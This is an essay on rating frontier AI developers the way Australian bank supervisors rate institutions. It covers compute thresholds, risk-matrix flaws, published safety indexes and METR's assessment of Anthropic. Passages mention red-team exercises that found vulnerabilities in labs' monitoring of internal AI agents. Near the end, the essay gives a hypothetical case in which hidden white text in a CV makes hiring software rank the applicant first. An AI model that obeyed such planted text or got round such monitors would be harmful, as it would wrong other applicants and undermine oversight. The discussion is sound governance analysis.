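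If a developer publishes its model's weights, customers who have downloaded them can go on using the model after the developer goes out of business. On the indicators, the developer therefore looks easier to replace and its closure looks less disruptive. But if someone later discovers that the model can help make a weapon, nobody can recall the copies. A count of downloads wouldn't be a good measure of how widely the model has spread, because one person can download the weights and share them with thousands.

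Averaging dependence and danger into one score would hide these differences. A developer with a highly dangerous internal model and no customers would receive a middling score. Assessing the two separately and letting the higher result set the impact tier would make more sense, for the same reason APRA now lets one bad rating determine an institution's overall risk.

### Choosing a proxy

A full assessment takes time and requires access to the company, so officials need a simpler measure to decide which developers to assess.

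| Proxy | How easily officials can check it | How a developer could game it | Fit to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fairly easily, from computing records | Split a training run or count it differently | Some link to danger, little to dependence |
| Research spending | Fairly easily, from audited accounts | Move costs to affiliates or relabel them | Some link to danger, little to dependence |
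| Revenue | Easily | With difficulty, since investors want it to be high | Some link to dependence, little to danger |
| Users | Easily for direct customers, but not for people using other companies' products | Define "user" narrowly | Good for dependence, poor for danger |
| Evaluated capability | With difficulty, because it takes experts and full access | Test less, or submit a weakened model | Best for danger, poor for dependence |

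The measures that are easiest to check tend to be the worst indicators of potential harm. Revenue is easy to audit and hard to disguise, but it doesn't capture internal use at all. Capability tests track the danger much more closely, but they give developers an incentive not to look for dangerous capabilities, which worries Ball and Ramakrishnan.

Toner and Fist, who summarised workshops on defining frontier AI, compare the gaming of compute thresholds to the way some customers avoid financial reporting rules. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers split a large payment into several smaller ones. Workshop participants considered adding other criteria, including test results, financial cost, energy use and how widely people use a model. Regulators could start with a narrow definition and add models later, or start with a broad one and let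 companies earn exemptions. The broad approach is easier for a supervisor than for a legislature, because officials can put a harmless developer in the lowest impact tier and rarely visit.

#### Why training compute became less reliable

Training compute was a reasonable first choice. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper by the Institute for Law & AI, notes that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, so it knows early whether a rule will apply. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, so a rule based on compute can easily miss the harm it was meant to prevent.

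For several years, the link between compute and capability was fairly strong. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the "scaling laws" that let researchers roughly predict a model's performance from the computation and data used in pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training. Pretraining a leading model also took so many chips and so much electricity that officials could identify the few companies doing it.

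Reasoning models weakened this link. Inference is the computation a model does when it answers a question, and a reasoning model can do more of it by working through many steps, trying several approaches and checking the results. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. The model may solve far harder problems if the developer lets it work for ten hours instead of ten seconds, but its training compute is still 9 × 10^25. Any extra training that teaches it to reason should count towards the total, but the ten hours of work don't. Caputo doubts that the EU's phrase about "cumulative" training compute can be read broadly enough to include inference.

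Developers have also learned to get more from each operation. If efficiency doubled every year, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need an eighth as many in three years, or 1.25 × 10^25. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one. OpenAI's o1-mini was an early warning that small models can be capable.

Caputo wrote in January 2025, when several leading developers had reportedly found their latest large pretraining runs disappointing. Whether pretraining had reached a limit was disputed even then, but the argument against a simple compute threshold doesn't depend on the answer. Even if larger training runs kept producing better models, the threshold would miss capability gained in other ways.

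A supervisor who rates companies could use a broader measure, the total computing capacity that a developer controls. A developer couldn't lower this total by splitting a training run or by shifting work from training to inference. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used a similar measure for data centres, with a threshold of 10^20 operations a second. Total capacity includes computers that only serve ordinary customers, so it would overstate the danger from a company with a popular but unremarkable chatbot. It would still be a better starting point than the training compute of one model.

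Caputo also suspects that the EU's rules work partly because officials already know which companies to watch. When OpenAI makes a new model, the European Commission can decide that the rules cover it. In practice, a rule about models may already depend on an informal list of developers. This would be much less reliable if many more companies reached the frontier.

### Thresholds that drift

Any fixed figure goes out of date, as bank regulators know from long experience. In early 2026 APRA was consulting on changes to the size thresholds that help decide which rules apply to a bank. These thresholds are separate from the impact tiers in the SRI Model. The Australian Institute of Company Directors explains in its submission, AICD (2026), that a bank would count as a "significant financial institution" from A$30 billion in assets instead of A$20 billion. APRA would also create a category for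 the most significant banks, starting at A$300 billion.

The institute supported the change but wanted a formal process for reviewing the thresholds at least every two to three years, to allow for inflation, growth and changes in the industry. That interval would be reasonable for banks. A bank whose assets grow by 6% a year takes about seven years to grow by half, the size of the threshold increase APRA proposed. A developer whose spending doubled every year would be spending half as much again after seven months, and eight times as much after three years.

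Over time, a fixed compute threshold also covers more ordinary models and misses more dangerous ones. Raising the threshold excludes the ordinary models, but it also excludes more of the dangerous ones.

California's legislators tried to guard against each problem in turn while drafting SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares two versions of the bill. The May 2024 version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second test would have covered small, efficient models. The final version replaced it with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million, which would have excluded large models once they became cheap to train. A regulator could have adjusted the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature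 could have changed the cost threshold.

APRA's impact tiers suggest a way around some of this, because APRA defines each tier by the effects an institution could have. Tier 1 is for institutions that could have a large effect on the financial system as a whole, and that definition doesn't need updating every time banks grow. A supervisor could define the top impact tier for AI developers in the same way, for example as those whose failure could kill many people or disable essential services across a country. Officials could then revise the compute, spending and capability figures they use as evidence without redefining the tier.

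They would also have to move developers between classes quickly. The institute wants banks that move up a class to have at least 12 months to prepare for the extra requirements. An AI developer could train and release several new models in that time. It would be safer to begin the closer examination immediately and allow a delay only for duties that take time to meet, such as hiring staff or preparing a new report.

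## What would probability mean, and could a supervisor judge it?

A prudential rating also needs a judgement of how likely the harm is, but APRA's original method for judging this doesn't work for frontier AI developers. APRA derived the curve behind its PAIRS probability index from rating agencies' long records of borrower defaults, and nobody has such a record for severe harm from frontier models.

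A few years without a disaster are too few to show that the probability of one is low. If six developers each had a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that none of them caused one in four years. Ruling out a 1% annual chance with the same confidence would take about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 60 years of observing five developers. Even that assumes the risk stays constant, and the models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2023.

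People would also disagree about what belongs in the record, because a developer's failure may not be as clearly defined as a default, which has a date and an amount. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recounts that journalists pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use didn't violate the company's red lines because a human kept the final decision. Careful people might disagree about whether to include that strike in a list of developer failures.

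### Judging controls instead of odds

Officials can judge how good a developer's controls are without knowing the chance of a disaster. When OpenAI's internet restrictions failed in September, an examiner could have lowered the company's rating for containment that day. But the examiner would have learned very little from the failure about whether the chance of a catastrophe next year is one in a hundred or one in a million.

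APRA's SRI Model relies mostly on this kind of judgement, most clearly in its newer categories, such as culture. Default records don't directly measure a bank's culture. A supervisor who gives culture a poor letter grade is comparing what officials found with what they expect of a well-run bank, and that grade can decide the overall result without anyone estimating the odds of failure.

A developer's risk rating could work in the same way. The supervisor would judge how well the developer's controls, and its ability to limit the damage when they fail, match the danger of its activities. A developer's rating could then get worse if its models became more dangerous while its safeguards stayed the same.

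### What an examiner would ask for

The SRI Model's categories fall broadly into three groups: the risks of the business before controls, the governance and risk management that should contain those risks, and the resilience to cope if containment fails. Each group has a counterpart at an AI developer.

| Group | What the examiner judges | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Gross risk | Capabilities | Test results for the strongest internal model, using the tools and time a determined attacker would have |
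| | Release plans | Dates when staff and customers will get access, and any plan to publish the weights |
| | Competitive pressure | Board papers about rivals' releases, and cases where managers shortened a test to meet a date |
| Governance and risk management | Board | Minutes of the last decisions that directors delayed or refused on safety grounds |
| | Safety function | Its budget, its share of computing power and a list of who can overrule it |
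| | Security | Results of staged break-ins, and a list of everyone who can copy the weights |
| | Internal audit | Open findings, with the age of each and the person responsible |
| Resilience | Halting | Timed drills that officials start without warning |
| | Rolling back | Proof that an older model can take over important work |
| | Containing | Tests of whether a model can reach systems that it shouldn't |
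| | Compensating | Insurance, reserves and the harms that the policies exclude |

Officials consider capabilities in both ratings. For impact, they ask how much damage a capability could do, and for probability, whether the developer's plans make that damage more likely, for example by giving 5,000 employees a new model before anyone has finished testing it.

Competitive pressure is harder to document, but changes to a company's safety policies can be evidence of it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the retreat as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have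 a durable replacement. An examiner could compare the old and new versions of each policy and ask for the emails and minutes that led to the change. The reason might be innocent, since a company may drop a promise it could never have kept, but the records would still show how managers behave when safety puts the company at a disadvantage.

The most useful thing to know about a developer's governance is who can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Outsiders may struggle to settle how such arrangements work in practice, but an examiner could ask to see the safety team's last objection and how managers responded.

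Interviews also matter because a good written policy may have little effect in practice. The institute thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a former employee can say about the company.

Resilience at a bank largely means capital, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer them. A developer's reserves can pay victims after an accident but don't make it any less deadly, so a large bank balance shouldn't offset poor containment. Officials could test some of the other abilities in this group, for example by timing whether a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds, as OpenAI says it can. Others depend on earlier choices, since a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the model, however many drills it runs.

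### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has come closest to doing this kind of work. In 2026 it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which affects how soon the company's models will become more dangerous. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

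The team held about 15 interviews and studied records on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling the access unprecedented and saying that it included forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

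Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one wouldn't have surprised them. The published evidence comes mainly from a composite of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

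When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure.

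Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could see steady progress apart from a single jump when Mythos appeared. Adding the models that Anthropic had kept internal makes that reading hard to defend, and it raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR also recorded the day each model became available to most employees, which would be useful to any supervisor concerned with internal deployment.

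#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The evidence it couldn't discuss included forecasts, estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks.

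Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both points seem fair. If fast progress is the danger, publishing instructions for it would work against safety. But the public has to trust two and a half people's reading of evidence that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations.

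A more serious gap is that METR never completed a planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. An examiner could learn a good deal about a developer's priorities from that split, and a supervisor with legal powers could insist on seeing it. Banks don't decide which evidence their supervisors see, even though the supervisors keep plenty of it secret from the public.

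METR also had potential conflicts of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also published criticism of redactions, though it acknowledged that it might lose access in future as a result.

#### The August risk report

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had said about its research in August. Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling, in the public version of its risk report, and was less definite in the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

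The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in either number. The public wording was misleading because it suggested that Anthropic could tell whether the figure was above or below two. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' assessment, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

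METR had been harsher about the previous edition, which Anthropic published in February. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. Relying on staff impressions would still have badly misled an examiner in the autumn. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work, while METR's best guess was that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of two.

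#### From acceleration to controls

All this mostly concerns gross risk and doesn't show whether Anthropic's safeguards are keeping up. METR has tested some controls separately, and lists two three-week exercises. One tested part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and METR published the results in March. The other tested OpenAI's monitoring, with results published in October, and included a tester from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, though METR hasn't verified this.

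Nobody could fairly rank the two companies on these results, because the testers and the systems they tested were different. A pilot earlier in the year is a better precedent for comparison. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the same month at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all voluntarily accepted the same outside examination. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning those models write out before answering. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR studied the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies. That is a large part of what a risk rating would cover, but a rating would also cover much else, such as the board and the ability to compensate victims.

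### Grades from published documents

Two organisations already publicly rate developers, mostly without this kind of access. The better-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's index, now in its fourth edition. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then each graded the developers in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they chose. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0.

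| Developer | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
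| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The last column covers preparation for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Since the scores are averages, a developer's good marks elsewhere partly offset a bad one there, as they would have under PAIRS. Letting the worst grade decide, as the SRI Model can, would avoid that. But it would give both Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, or lower if another area were worse, and six of the nine developers an F. A supervisor who copied APRA's rule would need standards that distinguish between bad and very bad to be able to use the ratings to decide whom to visit first.

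OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions. It missed the 2.3 needed for a C+ by about 0.02. If two or three reviewers had graded it one step higher in a single area, such as a B- instead of a C+, it would not have been downgraded. Whether a gap that small means anything depends on how much the reviewers disagreed. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that they all thought the company mediocre or that some thought it good and others terrible.

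The index also depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. A 35-question survey was meant to fill some of the gaps, but only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims, that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety, and that it may undervalue safety culture. It couldn't assess how much developers invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. An examiner would start with many of the things the Institute couldn't verify or assess.

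xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't return the survey. The reviewers had substantive complaints as well, including the absence of tests for automated AI research. But readers can't tell how much of the fall reflects what xAI does and how much reflects what it stopped disclosing. A few indicators also measure something other than safety practice. One gives credit for answering the institute's own survey, and another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe.

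SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only the safety frameworks that developers publish. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe its method, which scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. According to Semafor, a framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% for exemplary measures. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

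The fixed weights in SaferAI's ratings make it easier to see where a score comes from. A score sheet from the 2025 edition, published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), gives a quarter of the total to identifying risks, and a fifth of that quarter to open-ended searches for dangers nobody has listed yet. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all scored 0% on those searches, and OpenAI scored 3%. SaferAI deserves credit for checking, because bank supervisors have repeatedly missed dangers that weren't on their lists. But a developer could ignore unknown dangers completely and lose only five points out of 100.

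The two ratings aren't independent, so they are a poor check on each other. In its section on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's criteria and much of its evidence, although the institute's own reviewers choose the grades. If both rank a company first, that may only mean they read the same well-written document.

### Ignorance expressed as a number

Critics of any such rating can therefore make a strong case. Nobody knows how often frontier models cause severe harm, and experts don't agree on which safeguards prevent it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes the lack of a stable scientific consensus, and adds that some of the developers' emerging practices conflict with established risk management or may undermine it. A panel that grades companies under these conditions may be measuring good writing, openness or its own members' opinions. But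 ministers and customers will read a "B" as a measure of safety, and might be less careful than they would have been with no rating.

A supervisor can reply that a rating doesn't have to be a calibrated probability to be useful. Officials need to know whom to examine first, and they need a reason they can defend for asking a company to change. Suppose examiners discover that a developer's whole safety argument depends on an internet block that nobody has tried to break, and they can't tell whether the chance of serious harm is 0.1% a year or 5%. Testing the block might take a week and is worth doing in either case, so even a rough rating can support a request for the test. Examiners should want much better evidence before they stop the company's training for three months.

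The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025) similarly wants numerical estimates of risk where modelling makes them possible, but warns that some would have "unacceptably large error bars" and recommends working through scenarios in those cases. It still wants risk managers to sort AI systems into risk classes at defined points in their life, so it doesn't treat the lack of a reliable number as a reason not to classify.

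I find the reply mostly convincing on the question of probability, but an ordering isn't quite enough.

Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's index with a C+, but a supervisor also has to know whether the best developer is good enough. Each grade therefore needs a written standard. For example, a supervisor might give no developer better than a D for security unless outside testers have tried to steal its model weights in the past six months.

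The rating should also show how much the examiners know. If officials worsened a developer's score when they lacked information, as Mehta proposes, a single letter wouldn't show whether they had found a weakness or hadn't been able to look. They could record something like "C, possibly B to D, from documents only". The sensible first step is to send examiners when the range is wide, whereas a bad letter with a narrow range means the company has something to fix. If a developer refused to let examiners in, officials could give it a bad letter for refusing and record that as the reason.

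### How to tell whether a rating measures anything

The first test is whether different people reach the same result. Two teams could examine the same developer separately and write down their letters before they talk. APRA's supervisors compared their PAIRS scores in forums, which probably made the scores more consistent, but people can agree after a discussion and still be wrong. With five developers and the 11 items in the table of evidence above, two teams would produce 55 pairs of letters, enough to show which items they could judge reliably. The Future of Life Institute could do a version of this now by publishing how far its reviewers' grades differed, without identifying who gave which.

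Agreement isn't enough, because two teams can make the same mistake. A useful rating should also predict later events. Catastrophes are too rare to test this, so supervisors would have to use smaller events, such as a safeguard failing an outside test or a developer leaving a serious finding unfixed past the deadline. The number of incidents a developer reports would be a poor measure, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more of them. A fairer test would have the same outsiders try the same attacks on every developer, without knowing the ratings.

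Even then, with so few companies, luck would be hard to rule out. Someone who ranked five developers at random would pick both the best and the worst correctly one time in 20. Officials would need several rounds of results, and they would do better to test each part of the rating separately, for example by checking whether a poor grade for containment predicts containment failures.

They should also check that examining a company from the inside improves on reading its publications. Cole and Gunther made that comparison for banks when they tested examiners' ratings against public accounts. For developers, one team could rate each company from published documents and another with full access. If the second team's ratings did not predict later failures better than the first team's, the visits would be hard to justify. METR's work on the August risk report suggests the visits would be worthwhile,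 because the private version changed what a reader would conclude, but this evidence comes from one section of one company's report.

Old cases offer a quicker check. Examiners could assess the safety arguments for several controls, some that later failed and some that held, with names and dates removed. OpenAI's argument from before September would be good to include, because a competent examiner should ask how the company knew that its internet restrictions would hold.

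## What would a developer rating show that use tiers do not?

Suppose a supervisor oversees four hypothetical AI companies. Developer A builds some of the world's most capable models and controls them well. Developer B's models are just as capable, but it guards them poorly and lets commercial managers overrule its safety team. Developer C is a mid-sized company with the worst possible controls. Developer D is a small firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, which it built on B's model.

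The table gives each company an impact index and an overall score on APRA's old PAIRS scales, along with an attention index calculated as before. The inputs are made up, and nobody has calibrated either scale for AI.

| Developer | Impact index | Overall score | Probability index | Attention index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leading developer, strong controls | 250 | 1.0 | 1 | 16 |
| B: leading developer, weak controls | 250 | 2.5 | 39 | 99 |
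| C: mid-sized developer, very weak controls | 2.25 | 4.0 | 256 | 24 |
| D: small maker of hiring software | 0.25 | 2.0 | 16 | 2 |

B gets about six times as much attention as A, although a failure at either would do the same damage. That seems sensible, as does D's place at the bottom. But the index ranks A below C, so a supervisor who followed it would spend more time on a mid-sized company than on one of the most powerful AI developers in the world.

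### Why A ranks below C

A failure at A would do about 111 times as much damage as one at C, but under PAIRS a failure at C counts as 256 times as likely. If both figures were right, C would have the higher expected damage and the order would be correct.

The order depends on small differences, though. If A's true score were 1.3 instead of 1.0, its attention index would be 27 and it would overtake C. APRA scored institutions in tenths, so an error of three steps in A's favor would be enough to hide this. The order also depends on the probability curve. If APRA had cubed the score instead of raising it to the fourth power, C's attention index would be 12, below A's, which would still be 16. Nobody knows whether either curve fits AI developers.

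The SRI Model avoids this result, and the circular problem behind it, because impact alone sets the depth of routine scrutiny. A and B would both be in impact tier 1 and get the deepest assessments whatever their scores, while C might be in impact tier 3 and D in impact tier 4. C's terrible controls would still put it in a high stage, and officials would press it hard to improve, but C's problems wouldn't lead them to look less closely at A.

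The old system would also have put B straight into Restructure, because B's impact rating is Extreme and its probability of failure is High. Yet B's score of 2.5 corresponds to a credit rating of BB, only a little below investment grade. Few governments would take over a leading AI developer on that evidence. The SRI Model's middle stages would give officials more room to demand specific repairs first.

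### One terrible weakness in a good company

Suppose that A scores 1.0 in nine equally weighted categories but 4.0 in a tenth, security, because several thousand employees can copy its model weights without anyone noticing. As with the institution whose risk governance was terrible, averaging gives a mild 1.3. If that is also A's overall score, with no adjustment for capital support, A's probability rating moves only from Low to Lower Medium. A would need the worst possible score in five of the ten categories to average 2.5, like B. Under the SRI Model, the bad security rating could determine A's stage on its own, which makes sense because strengths elsewhere, such as an excellent board, can't recover stolen weights.

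### What Cox found wrong with risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that combines likelihood and severity ratings into a priority level. APRA's SOARS grid was one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some AI developers include basic versions in their safety frameworks. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) identified four mathematical and practical weaknesses, which affect developer ratings to different degrees.

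#### Very different risks get the same rating

Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. In SOARS, each impact rating covered roughly a tenfold range, and the High probability rating covered indices from about 26 to 81, about a threefold range. Two institutions with the same impact rating and a High probability rating could therefore differ about thirtyfold in expected damage.

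The attention index has less of this problem because it uses numbers. A developer rating that used only letters and impact tiers would have more of it, especially in the top tier. Impact tier 1 might include both a developer whose failure could kill a thousand people and one whose failure could kill a million.

#### A smaller risk can get a higher rating

SOARS put a medium-impact institution with a High probability of failure in Mandated Improvement. Its expected damage on the PAIRS indices, impact times probability, was 2.25 × 81, or about 182. A high-impact institution with an Upper Medium probability was only in Oversight, although its expected damage was higher, at 22.5 × 16, or 360.

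No choice of categories can remove such reversals entirely. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that works through the proof, explains that points of equal risk form a curve, while the cells of a matrix have straight edges. Cox set three modest conditions, including that every hazard in the top category be worse than every hazard in the bottom one. For a three-by-three matrix with three categories, only one arrangement meets all three conditions. In that arrangement, the top category contains only the cell where likelihood and severity are both highest, and the bottom category contains all of the lowest row and column.

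Cox's exact arrangement doesn't carry over to PAIRS, because Cox's scales start at zero and APRA set a minimum above zero for its probability index. But it illustrates the difference between ranking hazards and deciding what to do about them. A company in Cox's lowest impact class could never leave the bottom category, however badly run it was. That may be right for a list of priorities, but someone still has to close a tiny insurer that is about to fail. The reversal in SOARS is a serious error if officials read a stance as a measure of importance, but a much smaller one if they read it as the treatment an institution needs. The SRI Model gives them less reason to read a stance as a measure of importance, because it records impact separately.

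Cox shows that when more severe hazards are less likely, a risk matrix can rank them less accurately than a coin toss would. In one example, likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, and the matrix splits each scale at 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a likelihood of 0.05 has expected damage of 0.035, but gets a medium rating because its severity is high. A hazard that scores 0.375 on both has expected damage of 0.14, but gets a low rating. Every medium hazard in this example has lower expected damage than every low one.

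Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked whether a risk matrix would rank smaller risks above larger ones, using Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions could spread. More severe infections were much rarer (a correlation of −0.81), but the matrix still put the larger risks in the higher category. They found a reversal only after they added artificial cases based on the pattern in the data. They recommend that matrices inform decisions but not drive them.

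AI developers may follow a similar pattern. The three companies that lead on capability also have the three best grades in the Future of Life Institute's July index, so the developers that could do the most damage may have the better controls. But more capable models are harder to control and more attractive to thieves, which would make failure more likely at the same companies. Nobody has enough data to tell which effect is stronger, which is a good reason to show impact and probability separately and not to rely on their product.

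#### The rating doesn't show where effort would help

Cox also argues that officials can't allocate resources well from a matrix's categories alone, because those categories don't show how much a measure would reduce the risk.

Suppose a year of pressure could lower B's score from 2.5 to 2.0. B's expected damage on the PAIRS indices would fall from about 9,800 to 4,000. If the same effort lowered C's score from 4.0 to 2.0, C's expected damage would fall from 576 to 36. The smaller improvement in B's score would reduce expected damage by more than ten times as much.

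By the same calculation, A has nothing to gain, because its probability index is already at the minimum. But the formula uses the score as an input, so it can't measure the value of checking whether the score is correct.

#### People may disagree about the inputs

Cox's most damaging point for AI is probably that two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk, because words such as "severe" require interpretation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that frontier safety frameworks often rely on tests for dangerous capabilities, which don't measure how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies they studied scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because their thresholds used words such as "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

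Meteorologists have the same difficulty with storm warnings, which many weather services base on risk matrices. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) propose a system of graded warnings that starts from probabilistic forecasts and lets forecasters check afterwards how good the warnings were. AI supervisors could also check their ratings afterwards, but they lack such forecasts and will always have fewer disasters to check against than weather services have storms.

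### How the EU would classify the same four companies

The EU's rules would put the four companies in a quite different order.

| Developer | Treatment under the SRI Model, for illustration | Treatment under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A | Impact tier 1, Stage 1 | Systemic-risk duties for its leading models |
| B | Impact tier 1, Stage 3 | The same as A |
| C | Impact tier 3, Stage 4 | General-purpose duties, plus systemic-risk duties if a model crosses the threshold or the Commission designates it |
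| D | Impact tier 4, Stage 1 or 2 | High-risk use tier, because employers use its software for hiring |

No use tier separates A from B. If both sell a chatbot, both have to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and if an employer adapts either company's model for hiring, the resulting system is high-risk. The systemic-risk category, which applies to the models themselves, doesn't separate them either. Officials who examined B under those rules might well find violations, and could then order it to improve or fine it. But B's class would stay the same, as would A's if it dismissed its whole security team.

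Real developers differ in this way too. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for documenting a senior executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. An examiner with access might find an audit team that a company hadn't mentioned in writing, which would change the company's rating without changing its legal class.

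D is the reverse case. Its software could unfairly reject thousands of applicants. The use tier accounts for that harm, but an attention index of 2 would hardly justify a supervisor's visit. Small harms can also add up. D's expected damage on the PAIRS indices is only 4, but 100 companies like D would total 400, compared with 250 for A. A supervisor who rated each company separately would put all 100 at the bottom of the list, whereas a rule for hiring software covers all of them without ranking them.

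But D's high-risk duties don't start until December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that if a supplier lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the start date, later units of the same type and model can benefit from a grace period. So D has an incentive to start selling its current version before that date.

### Dividing the work

The two systems could divide the work by who can fix each problem. Officials who rate developers would examine how A and B guard their models, use them internally and respond when a safeguard fails. Officials who enforce rules on use would check whether D's software treats applicants fairly and whether rejected applicants can have a person review the decision.

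Some problems would concern both groups. Suppose applicants discover that an instruction hidden in a CV, in white text on a white background, makes D's software rank them first. An employer complains to the national authority responsible for hiring software. If only D's product has the flaw, D should fix it. But if products from six other suppliers fail in the same way, and all of them use B's model, the cause is probably in the model. The authority should then pass its findings to B's supervisor, who could ask when B learned of the flaw, whether it warned its customers and why its tests missed it, and use the answers as evidence for B's rating.

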